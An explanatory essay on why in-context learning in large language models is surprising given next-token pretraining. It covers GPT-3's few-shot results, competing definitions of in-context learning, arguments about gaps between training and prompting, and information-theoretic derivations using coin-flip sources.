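# Why in-context learning is surprising given next-token pretraining

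## What next-token training rewards and what few-shot prompting asks

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to perform a task after reading a few examples of it, with no change to the model. For example, if someone types a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, the model will usually give the French for it. OpenAI's GPT-2 showed signs of this ability in 2019, and GPT-3 made it famous a year later. It puzzled people because developers had trained these models to predict text and, as researchers wrote on the Stanford AI Lab blog, nobody had trained them to learn from examples.

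### The training objective

Before a language model reads text, software splits it into tokens. A token may be a short word, a fragment of a long one or a punctuation mark, and in GPT-3 the average token covers about 0.7 of a word. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. Windows have since grown much larger. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented model family that handles about 65,000 tokens.

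Given the tokens in the window, the model outputs a conditional probability distribution, which gives a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the fragment "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Its imaginary model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

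Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, scores these probabilities against real text. At each position the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the text continues with "all", the toy model's penalty is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the penalty is about 2.53. A model that put probability 1 on the right token would pay nothing. For a stretch of text with T predictions, the average penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

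$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens, and θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion of them. After each batch of text, an algorithm works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

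$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The symbol η is the step size. The largest GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million. The text came mostly from web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. After training, the weights are fixed and are the same for every user.

Every position in the sum has equal weight, so predicting a comma in a recipe counts as much as predicting the answer to an exam question, and neither is labeled as such. The sum includes predictions made from almost no context and predictions made from a nearly full window, so a model that uses earlier text well will have a lower loss than one that ignores it.

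### Prompts instead of weight updates

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model to make it do a particular job. They collected thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of the job and continued training on them, with the same kind of weight update as above. This specialised the model for that job, and the next job needed another dataset and another round of training.

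Prompting leaves the weights alone. The user writes some text, the prompt, and the model continues it. Here is a complete few-shot prompt, which Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, use as their example:

```
hello->bonjour
thank you->merci
goodbye->
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, each an input paired with its output. The last line is the query, an input without an output. The arrow has no built-in meaning, and the word "French" does not appear in the prompt. The model computes which tokens are likely to come next, as it did in pretraining, and the user hopes that "au revoir" is the most likely continuation.

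*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, established the terms for such prompts. A few-shot prompt contains as many demonstrations as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. A one-shot prompt contains one demonstration and a description of the task in ordinary language. A zero-shot prompt contains only the description, such as an instruction to translate English into French.

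For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, there is a compact way to write this down. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define the prediction as the candidate answer with the highest score given the demonstrations and the query. With the model's own probabilities as the score, that is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y\in Y}\; p_\theta(y \mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_k,y_k,x)$$

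where the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the k demonstrations, x is the query and Y is the list of candidates. The θ in this formula is the θ that pretraining left behind. Adding a demonstration changes what stands to the right of the bar, and with it the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes on the way to an output. It does not change θ. If the user deletes the demonstrations and starts again, the model is just as it was before.

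### What GPT-3 showed

Brown and colleagues described this as a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, with two nested loops. In the outer loop, pretraining, weight updates build a broad set of skills over billions of tokens. In the inner loop, which they called "in-context learning", the trained model adapts to whatever task is contained in the single sequence it is reading. They left open whether the model learns new tasks this way or recognises ones already seen in training.

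The idea had looked weak on GPT-2, which answered only 4 per cent of questions correctly on one standard test. Brown and colleagues hypothesized that scaling up would fix this. The table gives some of their results for the 175-billion-weight model. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on CoQA, where F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
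|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions, no documents supplied) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage), F1 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing random symbols from inside a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

GPT-3's headline result was 71.2 per cent on TriviaQA, which beat the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory, without any weight updates for the task. But the model already scored 64.3 per cent without demonstrations. The contribution of few-shot in-context learning is the difference between the scores with and without demonstrations, which is about seven points on TriviaQA, three and a half on CoQA and nearly 59 on the symbol-removal task. A high few-shot score doesn't show that demonstrations had a large effect, though people sometimes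 cite it as if it did.

Demonstrations can show a model what kind of answer a task requires. In LAMBADA, the correct answer is always the final word of a sentence, but a model that merely continues text has no indication of this and will spread its probability over other reasonable continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions so that the examples would indicate that one word was wanted. GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none but much better with more, perhaps because it needs several to pick up the pattern. (The zero-shot score comes from a different prompt format, so the comparison is a little rough.) Demonstrations do not always work. Few-shot GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, no better than chance, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never restore a word spelled backwards.

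The other finding was that the gap between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy widened as models grew. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, and averaged their accuracy over 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size, but few-shot accuracy rose faster. On the symbol-removal task, accuracy also rose more steeply with the number of demonstrations in the larger models. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 per cent and raised the largest one's by about 10 per cent. Brown and colleagues took these results as a hint that larger models are better meta-learners, though they warned against treating the 42-test average as a rigorous benchmark.

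### A narrow sense and a broad sense

"In-context learning" has a second meaning that is easily confused with the first. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces one to the GPT-3 paper (2020) and the other to work from the same year by Jared Kaplan and others, which measured how the loss changes as a model gets further into a text.

In the narrow sense, a model learns in context if it does a task more accurately with k demonstrations in the prompt than with none. Writers who don't specify a sense usually mean this one.

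In the broad sense, a model learns in context if it predicts later tokens better than earlier ones. Here the relevant quantity is the expected loss at a single position,

$$c_t = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)\right]$$

and in-context learning is the fall in c_t as t grows. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, use the term this way. Lampinen and colleagues go about as far as one can in this direction. On their view, any sequence task in which earlier material helps with later predictions involves a kind of in-context learning, and few-shot prompting is a fairly small corner of the territory. Working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" would count, and so would following an instruction or keeping up a role.

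These two senses of in-context learning can give different answers. Olsson and colleagues defined an in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means more learning. After an early stage of training, the score was nearly the same for all their models, from two-layer networks to one with 13 billion weights. Changing the two positions made little difference. The large models predicted better everywhere, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens and then improved by about the same amount as the small ones. So by this measure larger models hardly learn more from context, while by GPT-3's measure they learn considerably more. The two groups studied different models, and an equal drop from a lower starting loss may well be harder to achieve, so these results don't flatly contradict each other.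 But we can't assume that a result about one sense holds for the other.

It would be very strange if a model trained to predict text from its context got no better with more context. It is much less obvious that such a model should be able to use a list of unrelated word pairs to work out how to complete the next pair. Part of the dispute over whether in-context learning is surprising comes from the difference between these two abilities.

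### Why base models matter

A base model has only been pretrained, but most people today use language models that have been trained further. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes the usual sequence. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, using a chat template that marks where each begins, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. In preference tuning, they then train it to favour responses that people or other models have rated more highly.

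Base models provide better evidence than instruction-tuned models about why next-token prediction produces in-context learning. Instruction tuning rewards doing what the user wants, so a tuned model's skill at using demonstrations might come from the tuning. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion online, gave 32 demonstrations to base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and the tuned version did better in all three families. But *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, base models consistently did better than tuned ones when prompted to reason step by step without demonstrations. The tuned models caught up only when given examples. Demonstrations may therefore serve a different purpose in a tuned model,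 such as making up for something the tuning disrupted.

Instruction tuning can change even how a model continues a pattern. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) had to drop the chat template in few-shot experiments on instruction-tuned models for tasks such as copying the input or returning its last word, because with the template a model would answer the final question instead of following the examples. Experiments in *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) suggest a deeper change in how tuned models process information that recurs in the context, which matters here because a few-shot prompt is largely repetition.

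Base models' mistakes are hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that a textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the error, so a base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be predicting well. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks an ability. An improvement from adding demonstrations is easier to interpret, because the comparison is between the same model with and without them.

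Base models are also less purely trained on ordinary text than they were in 2020. Ettinger and colleagues built the Olmo 3 base models in three stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected data, and an extension to longer contexts. The middle stage includes instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. The training objective may still be next-token prediction, but some of the text now closely resembles the tasks people put in prompts. So good few-shot performance from a recent base model is weaker evidence about what models learn from ordinary text than the same performance from GPT-3 would be.

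One way around the problem is to train models only on text written before the task existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-weight model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They gave a series of such models randomly chosen functions in Python, a programming language created decades later, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than counterparts trained on the modern web, but they solved a few problems, and larger models solved more. Every correct solution was either a simple one-line program or a small edit of a program in the prompt. For example, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, a model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. The 13-billion-weight model can state a few facts about the Second World War and the United Nations,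 so some later text did get past the filter.

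## The argument that training and prompting do not match

In a 2022 post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, Xie and Min wrote that there is "seemingly a mismatch" between GPT-3's training and what it has to do when given a few-shot prompt, since it "isn't trained to learn from examples". They didn't think the fixed weights were the surprising part, because researchers had already built networks that learn from examples without weight updates. As *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) explains, those researchers designed the training specifically to encourage learning from examples.

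Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Next-token pretraining rewards a model for one thing, which is giving high probability to the token that comes next in ordinary text.
2. A model could do this as well as possible and still be unable to learn a task from demonstrations.
3. If a model could lack an ability and lose nothing in training, then the training objective alone does not explain why it has that ability.
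4. Large language models do learn tasks from demonstrations.
5. Therefore the training objective alone does not explain in-context learning.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 just describes the loss, and premise 3 is hard to deny. For example, a driving test doesn't explain why a driver can sing. Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Three gaps between training and prompting might make it true, and people often confuse them. The objective gap is that the loss has no term for learning from examples. The distribution gap is that few-shot prompts don't look like ordinary text. The task gap is that some prompts contain tasks that may never occur in the training text.

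*From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (Wibisono and Wang, 2024) gives the objective gap and the distribution gap as the two main reasons in-context learning is surprising. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review of open problems in that field, still calls it surprising and poorly understood. The reasons it gives include the objective gap, the fixed weights and the apparent absence of the ability in smaller models.

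### The objective gap

The formula for cross-entropy loss doesn't refer to learning from examples, but it also doesn't refer to spelling, French or the capital of Peru, all of which language models pick up.

Suppose a model has reached the tenth line of a web page that lists countries and their capitals. If it has picked up the pattern, it might give the right capital a probability of 0.9. If it hasn't, it might give 0.1, since on most pages many different words can follow a country's name. The loss, which is the negative natural log of that probability, is about 0.11 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. So a model that treats the first nine lines as examples has a much lower loss at this position, although nobody designed the loss for that purpose. Riechers and colleagues argue more generally that good prediction already requires adapting to context.

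The objective gap is therefore weak support for premise 2. An ability doesn't need its own term in the loss if it improves predictions that the loss already scores. The important questions are how often an ability does this on ordinary text, and whether the improvement carries over to the prompts people actually write.

### The distribution gap

People who build few-shot prompts usually pick the examples independently and put them one after another. Ordinary documents rarely have this structure. Xie and Min give the case of a news sentence about an American football championship that directly follows one about circulation revenue in Finland. A model trained on real documents will assign a very low probability to the jump between them. In their theory, such jumps are noise that the evidence within the examples has to outweigh.

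Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, faced the same difficulty when they set out to prove that in-context learning works under certain conditions. They had to assume that every token has some minimum probability above zero in every context. They point out that without this assumption, a prompt could have probability zero, and the model's prediction after it would be meaningless.

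Ordinary text does contain some lists. Xie and Min mention FAQ pages and the rows of tables, and other researchers have looked for less obvious patterns in prose that work like examples. So the distribution gap is wider for some prompts than for others. It can exist even when every word in the prompt is common. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, call an instruction "unsupported" if pretraining never paired it with the intended task. In Indian English, for example, "please revert" can mean "please reply". A model may have seen "revert" many times in discussions of code, where it means "undo", but never in a request to draft a reply.

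### The task gap

An unfamiliar prompt can still involve a familiar task. For example, GPT-3 was trained on plenty of French before anyone asked it to translate a list of French phrases. The task gap concerns prompts whose task is also new.

Xie and Min describe an example from a blog post by Rong, who gave GPT-3 a sorting task with the wrong labels. The right answer for a sport was "animal", and for a vegetable it was "sport". GPT-3 did almost perfectly. This was awkward for Xie and Min, whose own theory was that a model uses the prompt to locate something it learned in pretraining. Tong and colleagues show the difficulty with Bayes' rule:

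$$P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt}) \;\propto\; P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{task})\,P(\text{task})$$

If the task had probability zero in pretraining, the right-hand side is zero, and it stays zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

One reply is that the task was not really new. Xie and Min suggest that a model might combine familiar operations, such as sorting words into categories and swapping labels. Tong and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may be able to carry out a long task as a series of steps it already knows. These suggestions are plausible, but they make the task gap hard to establish. Whether a task is new then depends on how finely we divide tasks, and it is very difficult to show that something never occurs in hundreds of billions of tokens.

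Wibisono and Wang trained models on a small artificial corpus in which each sequence repeats a pattern set by its opening tokens. When the opening pattern was of a kind absent from training, the models failed to continue the repetition, whatever their architecture. So a model doesn't automatically extend a regularity to new cases, even when every sequence it has seen obeys that regularity.

### Two predictors with the same loss

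The distribution gap and the task gap matter because of what the loss leaves open. Imagine two predictors, A and B, which give exactly the same probabilities to all the text in the corpus and to any further text from the same sources. They differ only on lists of demonstrations such as this one, modelled on Rong's, and we'll suppose that such lists never occur in ordinary text:

```
tennis -> animal
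carrot -> sport
hockey -> animal
onion ->
```

A continues with "sport" and B with "vegetable". The loss is an average over ordinary text, so A and B have the same loss in training and on any held-out test text. More text of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them. If training produces A, the reason must be something other than the loss, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Researchers call a tendency to produce A rather than B an inductive bias.

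Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, built a real version of this situation. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, on strings such as "aaabbb", which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and an a never follows a b. Then they gave the model openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule and so have probability zero in the training distribution. The model still balanced the a's and b's 43.7 per cent of the time, on average over 20 training runs. An untrained model never did. The researchers also trained two models with an extra term in the loss, one on helpful examples and one on poisoned ones. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they balanced the a's and b's.

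One might object that no string of real text has a probability of exactly zero. If every string had some probability and a model matched the true distribution perfectly, it would have only one possible prediction for each prompt, and B would drop out. But real models match the distribution only approximately, and the same researchers proved that an approximate match is not enough. They started from a distribution that does learn in context, taken from Xie's theory. After prompts of a certain length, they swapped the probabilities of the most likely next token and the runner-up, and left everything else alone. The altered model now gives the wrong answer. If the two probabilities are a and b, the swap raises the average loss by

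$$P(\text{prompt})\times(a-b)\,\ln\frac{a}{b}$$

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the second factor is about 1.46. If one context in a billion is a prompt of this kind, the average loss rises by about 0.0000000015, which is too small to notice on a training curve. Longer prompts are rarer still, so however small the tolerance, the altered model falls within it when the prompts are long enough.

This makes premise 2 very nearly true as written, since a model can predict text almost perfectly and fail at in-context learning. But the proof shows only that such a model exists, not that training would ever produce it, and there is some reason to think it wouldn't. The altered model has to do everything the original does and also recognise few-shot prompts as a special case in which to answer wrongly. The proof also alters a different model for each prompt length, so it doesn't describe a single model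 that fails at every length. Reizinger and colleagues leave open how much adversarial data it would take to suppress in-context learning in practice. We could learn a lot from that amount about how strongly ordinary training favours A.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives direct evidence that training favors some models over others with the same loss. The researchers generated artificial text from known rules, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models almost down to it. Models with nearly the same loss still differed in performance on later tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and some kept improving after their loss had stopped falling. Models from standard training also beat models with the same loss that the researchers had deliberately trained to do badly on later tasks. The better models tended to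 be in flatter regions, where a small change to the weights has little effect on the loss. These models predicted masked tokens instead of next tokens, and the researchers tested them with fine-tuning and similar methods, so the result does not directly concern prompting. But Liu and colleagues note that Xie's group had seen larger models do better at in-context learning than smaller ones with similar loss.

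Some proofs that pretraining leads to in-context learning avoid this problem by assuming it doesn't arise. Wies and colleagues assume that the trained model is close to the true distribution after every possible context, but low average loss guarantees this only for contexts that appear often enough to affect the average. Tong and colleagues prove that enough demonstrations can outweigh a single unsupported instruction, because the evidence for the task grows with each example while the misleading effect of the instruction stays fixed. But their proof relies on an assumption about how the model's predictions extend to prompts outside its training distribution, and they acknowledge that the pretraining distribution alone doesn't determine this.

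### Why training on demonstrations doesn't settle it

Many experiments on in-context learning avoid ordinary text altogether. In a popular design, which Maleki and colleagues trace to Garg and others, each training sequence is a small regression problem:

$$x_1,\,y_1,\,x_2,\,y_2,\,\dots,\,x_T,\,y_T,\,x_{T+1}\qquad\text{with}\quad y_t=\beta^\top x_t+\text{noise}$$

Here β is a list of hidden coefficients that stay the same within a sequence but vary between sequences. The model has to predict the last y. Transformers trained this way predict about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for such problems, even on coefficients they have never seen.

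This result is important because it shows that a transformer can learn from examples without changing its weights, and that ordinary training can find weights that make this possible. But the design removes the gaps that made the ability puzzling in language models. The loss now scores answers to queries, so a predictor like B would have a very high loss. The test prompts also have the same form as the training sequences, and the new tasks belong to the same family as the old ones.

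Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of in-context learning in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*. "Meta-ICL" occurs in models explicitly trained on input-output pairs, while "emergent ICL" arises from next-token prediction on natural data. They argue that results about meta-ICL show that training can produce in-context learning, but don't explain why it appears in models that weren't trained for it.

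They also think that models trained explicitly for in-context learning behave differently from language models. In one experiment they cite, a model trained on linear and cosine functions failed on combinations of the two, whereas language models handle a wide range of problems. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) offers a closer comparison, since one of the language models it tested, MetaICL, had been explicitly trained on demonstrations from many datasets. Pairing inputs with the correct labels affected MetaICL's performance even less than that of the other models, and the format of the demonstrations affected it more. The researchers guessed that explicit training encourages a model to rely on whatever is easiest to use in a prompt. If so, training on demonstrations doesn't simply strengthen the abilities a model gets from pretraining.

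Still, Breslow and colleagues describe the claim that the two are fundamentally distinct as a working assumption, and the evidence for it is not much stronger than that. The two could share a mechanism, with a small network generalising narrowly because it has seen only two kinds of function and a language model generalising broadly because its training was broad. Even so, it seems clear that a result about one needs further argument before it applies to the other. There is a similar gap in the theory. According to Maleki and colleagues, most theories of in-context learning either assume an ideal predictor or construct suitable weights by hand, with no guarantee that standard training would arrive at them.

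### Early reactions to GPT-3

People began arguing about premises 2 and 4 as soon as GPT-3 appeared in 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern argued that prediction at a large enough scale should produce meta-learning, even though nobody had designed GPT-3 for it. He argued that a network can lower its loss quickly at first by memorising, but the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, and eventually a method for addition takes less room to store. He thought the same applied to learning itself, because given enough passages that each follow a slightly different rule, a general way of picking up rules will predict better than a separate record of each one. On this view, B is the more complicated predictor, since it would need the general method plus an exception for lists.

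Gwern was less confident about the broader idea behind this, the "pretraining thesis". It holds that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand it, because once the easy errors are gone, fixing the rest takes reasoning. He found this logically impeccable but unconvincing. It leaves open how much text or how large a network would be necessary, and subtle skills improve prediction very little. By his estimate, a model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would improve on one that guessed by less than 0.02 bits per character. GPT-3 convinced him, but he knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted that the ability would appear where it did.

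In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist questioned whether GPT-3 was learning from the examples in its prompt at all. He pointed out that its scores on a set of language tests rose with the first example and then stayed almost flat. He was also puzzled by the arithmetic tests, in which the prompt contained 50 worked sums. A model that already knew how to add wouldn't need 50 examples to find out that the plus sign had its usual meaning, and he doubted that GPT-3 was working out the rules of an arbitrary formal system from scratch, which would be astonishing. He was more impressed by a test in which GPT-3 used made-up words correctly in sentences, and complained that the GPT-3 paper made so little of it. In a later review he took back his remark that it was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable, but he still thought that calling few-shot prompting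 "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion.

He developed the point in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft that he published with a warning that he no longer endorsed all of it. He argued that nobody can learn French from 100 pairs of sentences, so GPT-3 must have known French already. He cited experiments by another writer, janus, who found that when GPT-3 failed to translate without examples, it had often not attempted a translation. It might output a blank line or repeat the French. Examples made it clear that the user wanted a translation, and once a prompt was clear enough, further examples brought no improvement. Average scores don't show this, because a mixture of good translations and non-attempts can score the same as uniformly mediocre translations.

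This explanation fits translation well, and probably trivia questions too, where GPT-3 gained little from examples. It fits some other results less well. In the symbol-removal test, GPT-3 did much better with many examples than with one, though a single example makes it fairly clear what the user wants. In Rong's test, GPT-3 had to get the label "animal" for a sport from the examples, because its knowledge of sports and vegetables could not have led it to that label.

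## The view that good prediction already requires adapting to context

Riechers and colleagues deny that there is any mismatch to explain. They argue that in-context learning follows mathematically from training any architecture close to the minimum next-token loss. They use "in-context learning" in the broad sense, to mean that loss falls as the model sees more context. Their short argument is mostly standard information theory.

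### The derivation

The training loss is the average over positions of c_t, the expected loss on the next token after t tokens of context:

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t$$

Each term in this sum has a floor. Suppose that the text comes from a true distribution q. The average penalty at a position is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and it then equals the entropy of the next token given the context:

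$$h_t=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)\right]$$

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is for someone who knows q. The difference between c_t and h_t is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. So the loss reaches its minimum only if the model gives the true probabilities after every context that can occur.

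The next step assumes that the source is stationary, meaning that a stretch of text has the same statistics wherever it begins. The entropy then cannot rise as the context grows:

$$h_t=H(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)\;\le\;H(w_{t+1}\mid w_2,\dots,w_t)=h_{t-1}$$

The inequality holds because extra information never makes an ideal predictor worse on average. The equality holds because the third expression describes a token with t−1 tokens before it, shifted by one place. Real documents aren't quite stationary, since they have beginnings and endings. But developers usually cut training sequences from a long run of text at arbitrary points, which makes the positions much more alike.

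Near the minimum, the model's loss c_t is close to the entropy h_t at most positions, so the loss falls where the entropy falls. A model that used only the last ten tokens could never get below h₁₀, however long the document. If the entropy keeps falling beyond ten tokens of context, such a model has a higher loss than necessary, and training will favour one that uses more context.

How strongly training favours adapting to context depends on the data, because the entropy of the next token cannot rise as context grows but may stay flat. Riechers and colleagues checked this by training small transformers on several artificial sources. When the source was a single biased coin, past flips did not help predict the next one, and the loss was the same at every position. When the source never produced two 1s in a row, all of the improvement came from seeing one token. A third source always put an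 even number of 1s between two 0s, and the loss fell exponentially towards its floor as context grew.

### Documents that come from different sources

A source is ergodic if one long enough sample displays all of its statistics. Web text is non-ergodic because each document comes from one of many sources. Reading more of a recipe, for example, won't show how Danish courts write their rulings. Riechers and colleagues point out that the word after "Mr." is often "Dursley" in a Harry Potter book and "Wonka" in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. A reader who has seen the name once knows to expect it after the next "Mr."

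The simplest case is a bag with two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. For each document, someone draws a coin at random, flips it many times and writes down the results. Before the first flip, heads and tails are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the first flip is heads, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that this is the coin that favours heads. The probability of another head is then

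$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

The entropy of a flip with these odds is about 0.68 bits. A first flip of tails has the mirror-image effect. The uncertainty can't fall below about 0.47 bits per flip, which is what someone who knew which coin it was would still face.

| Flips seen | Average uncertainty about the next flip (bits) | Excess over the floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
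| 1 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Coin known | 0.47 | 0 |

These are averages, and the uncertainty can rise in a particular document. If a document starts with a head and a tail, in either order, the two cancel out and the uncertainty returns to 1 bit. This happens in 18 per cent of documents.

A network with fixed weights can make these predictions because the rule for turning past flips into a probability is the same in every document. A network that ignored the context would have a loss of 1 bit per flip, or 100 bits for a document of 100 flips. The ideal predictor's loss is less than 48 bits. Not knowing the coin at the start adds at most 1 bit to the total loss, however long the document is.

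Now suppose that the bag contains coins of every possible bias, all equally likely. After k heads in n flips, the best estimate of the probability of heads is (k+1)/(n+2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. For example, after seven heads in ten flips it is 8/12, or about 0.67. The model can no longer just decide between two known coins, and has to estimate a number. With this bag, every count of heads from 0 to n is equally likely, so the average uncertainty is

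$$h_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}B\!\left(\frac{k+1}{n+2}\right)$$

where B(p) is the entropy of a flip that lands heads with probability p. Riechers and colleagues show that this approaches half a nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and that the excess after n flips is approximately

$$h_n-h_\infty\approx\frac{1}{2n}$$

So the excess is about 0.05 nats after ten flips and 0.005 after a hundred, halving each time the context doubles. With only a few coins, the excess eventually shrinks much faster, because the evidence soon rules out all but one of them.

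### An earlier version of the argument

A year before GPT-3, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the same theory for networks that adapt through their memory. In their set-up, a program picks a hidden source θ, generates a sequence from it and trains the network to predict each symbol. The loss never refers to θ. They showed that the predictor with the lowest expected loss is nevertheless

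$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

where x with the subscript "<t" means everything before the current symbol. In words, the best predictor averages the predictions of all the sources and gives more weight to those that fit the sequence so far. The network doesn't have to calculate this sum. During training it fits a function from histories to good predictions, so most of the work of updating on evidence is done before the network meets a new sequence. Ortega and colleagues call this amortised updating.

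Researchers trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten coin flips. This kind of network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. The ideal predictor needs to track only the number of heads and tails so far, so heads followed by tails should leave it in the same state as tails followed by heads. When the researchers plotted the network's memory states, they found a grid very similar to the one this theory predicts.

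Ortega and colleagues were describing training designed to produce adaptation. Riechers and colleagues apply the theory to ordinary pretraining, where documents replace the sequences, and the coins are replaced by genres, authors and topics. Ortega and colleagues had partly anticipated this when they argued that meta-learning could arise spontaneously in a network with limited memory trained on a single long stream of data. They warned that the network's designers couldn't easily control what it would learn.

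### How closely trained networks follow the theory

To test the many-coin result, Riechers and colleagues trained five-layer transformers on bags of evenly spaced coins. The loss, averaged over the coins in a bag, came to match the predicted curve. As the number of coins grew, the curve approached the 1/(2n) law.

They also gave the networks sequences from a fair coin, which was one of the coins in the bag. At first the loss rose with context, as the theory predicts, because the first flip is evidence for a biased coin whether it lands heads or tails. More flips corrected the mistake. So how quickly a model adapts to one source depends on what other sources were in its training data.

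The claim that the architecture doesn't matter holds up fairly well. In a toy version of the Dursley and Wonka example, a recurrent network reached nearly the same loss as a transformer at every position, even though it cannot contain induction heads, the attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token. But details can matter, since the transformers trained on coins matched the first few points of the curve only when every sequence began with a special start marker.

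Feder and Urbanke (2026) made more demanding comparisons in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained one two-layer transformer on coins with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins of every bias. They tested both models on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. The first model had an advantage because it had learned that no other coins exist. Its total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second model's. For two ideal Bayesian predictors, each with the same background knowledge as one of the models, the difference was 2.290 bits.

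Small networks did worse when the structure was hidden. In one test, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair, and the two halves followed separate patterns. The assignment of symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer models were still slightly worse than a predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training came within about 0.002 bits of the ideal. This matters because the derivation applies only to models near the minimum, which a network may be too small or too briefly trained to reach.

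### Loss by position on real text

The coin-flip example has a known answer, but whether context helps as much in predicting real text has to be measured. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues plotted a model's loss at each position in a 1,024-token window. The loss fell as a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. They weren't sure whether this was due to the structure of language or to something about the network and its training.

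A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), suggests that this decline in loss depends heavily on the data. The researchers found a similar decline for video, frame by frame, but not for images generated one pixel at a time, where the loss was highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. That fits the derivation, since images are not stationary. The subject of a photograph tends to be in the middle, and a face remains hard to predict however much background comes before it.

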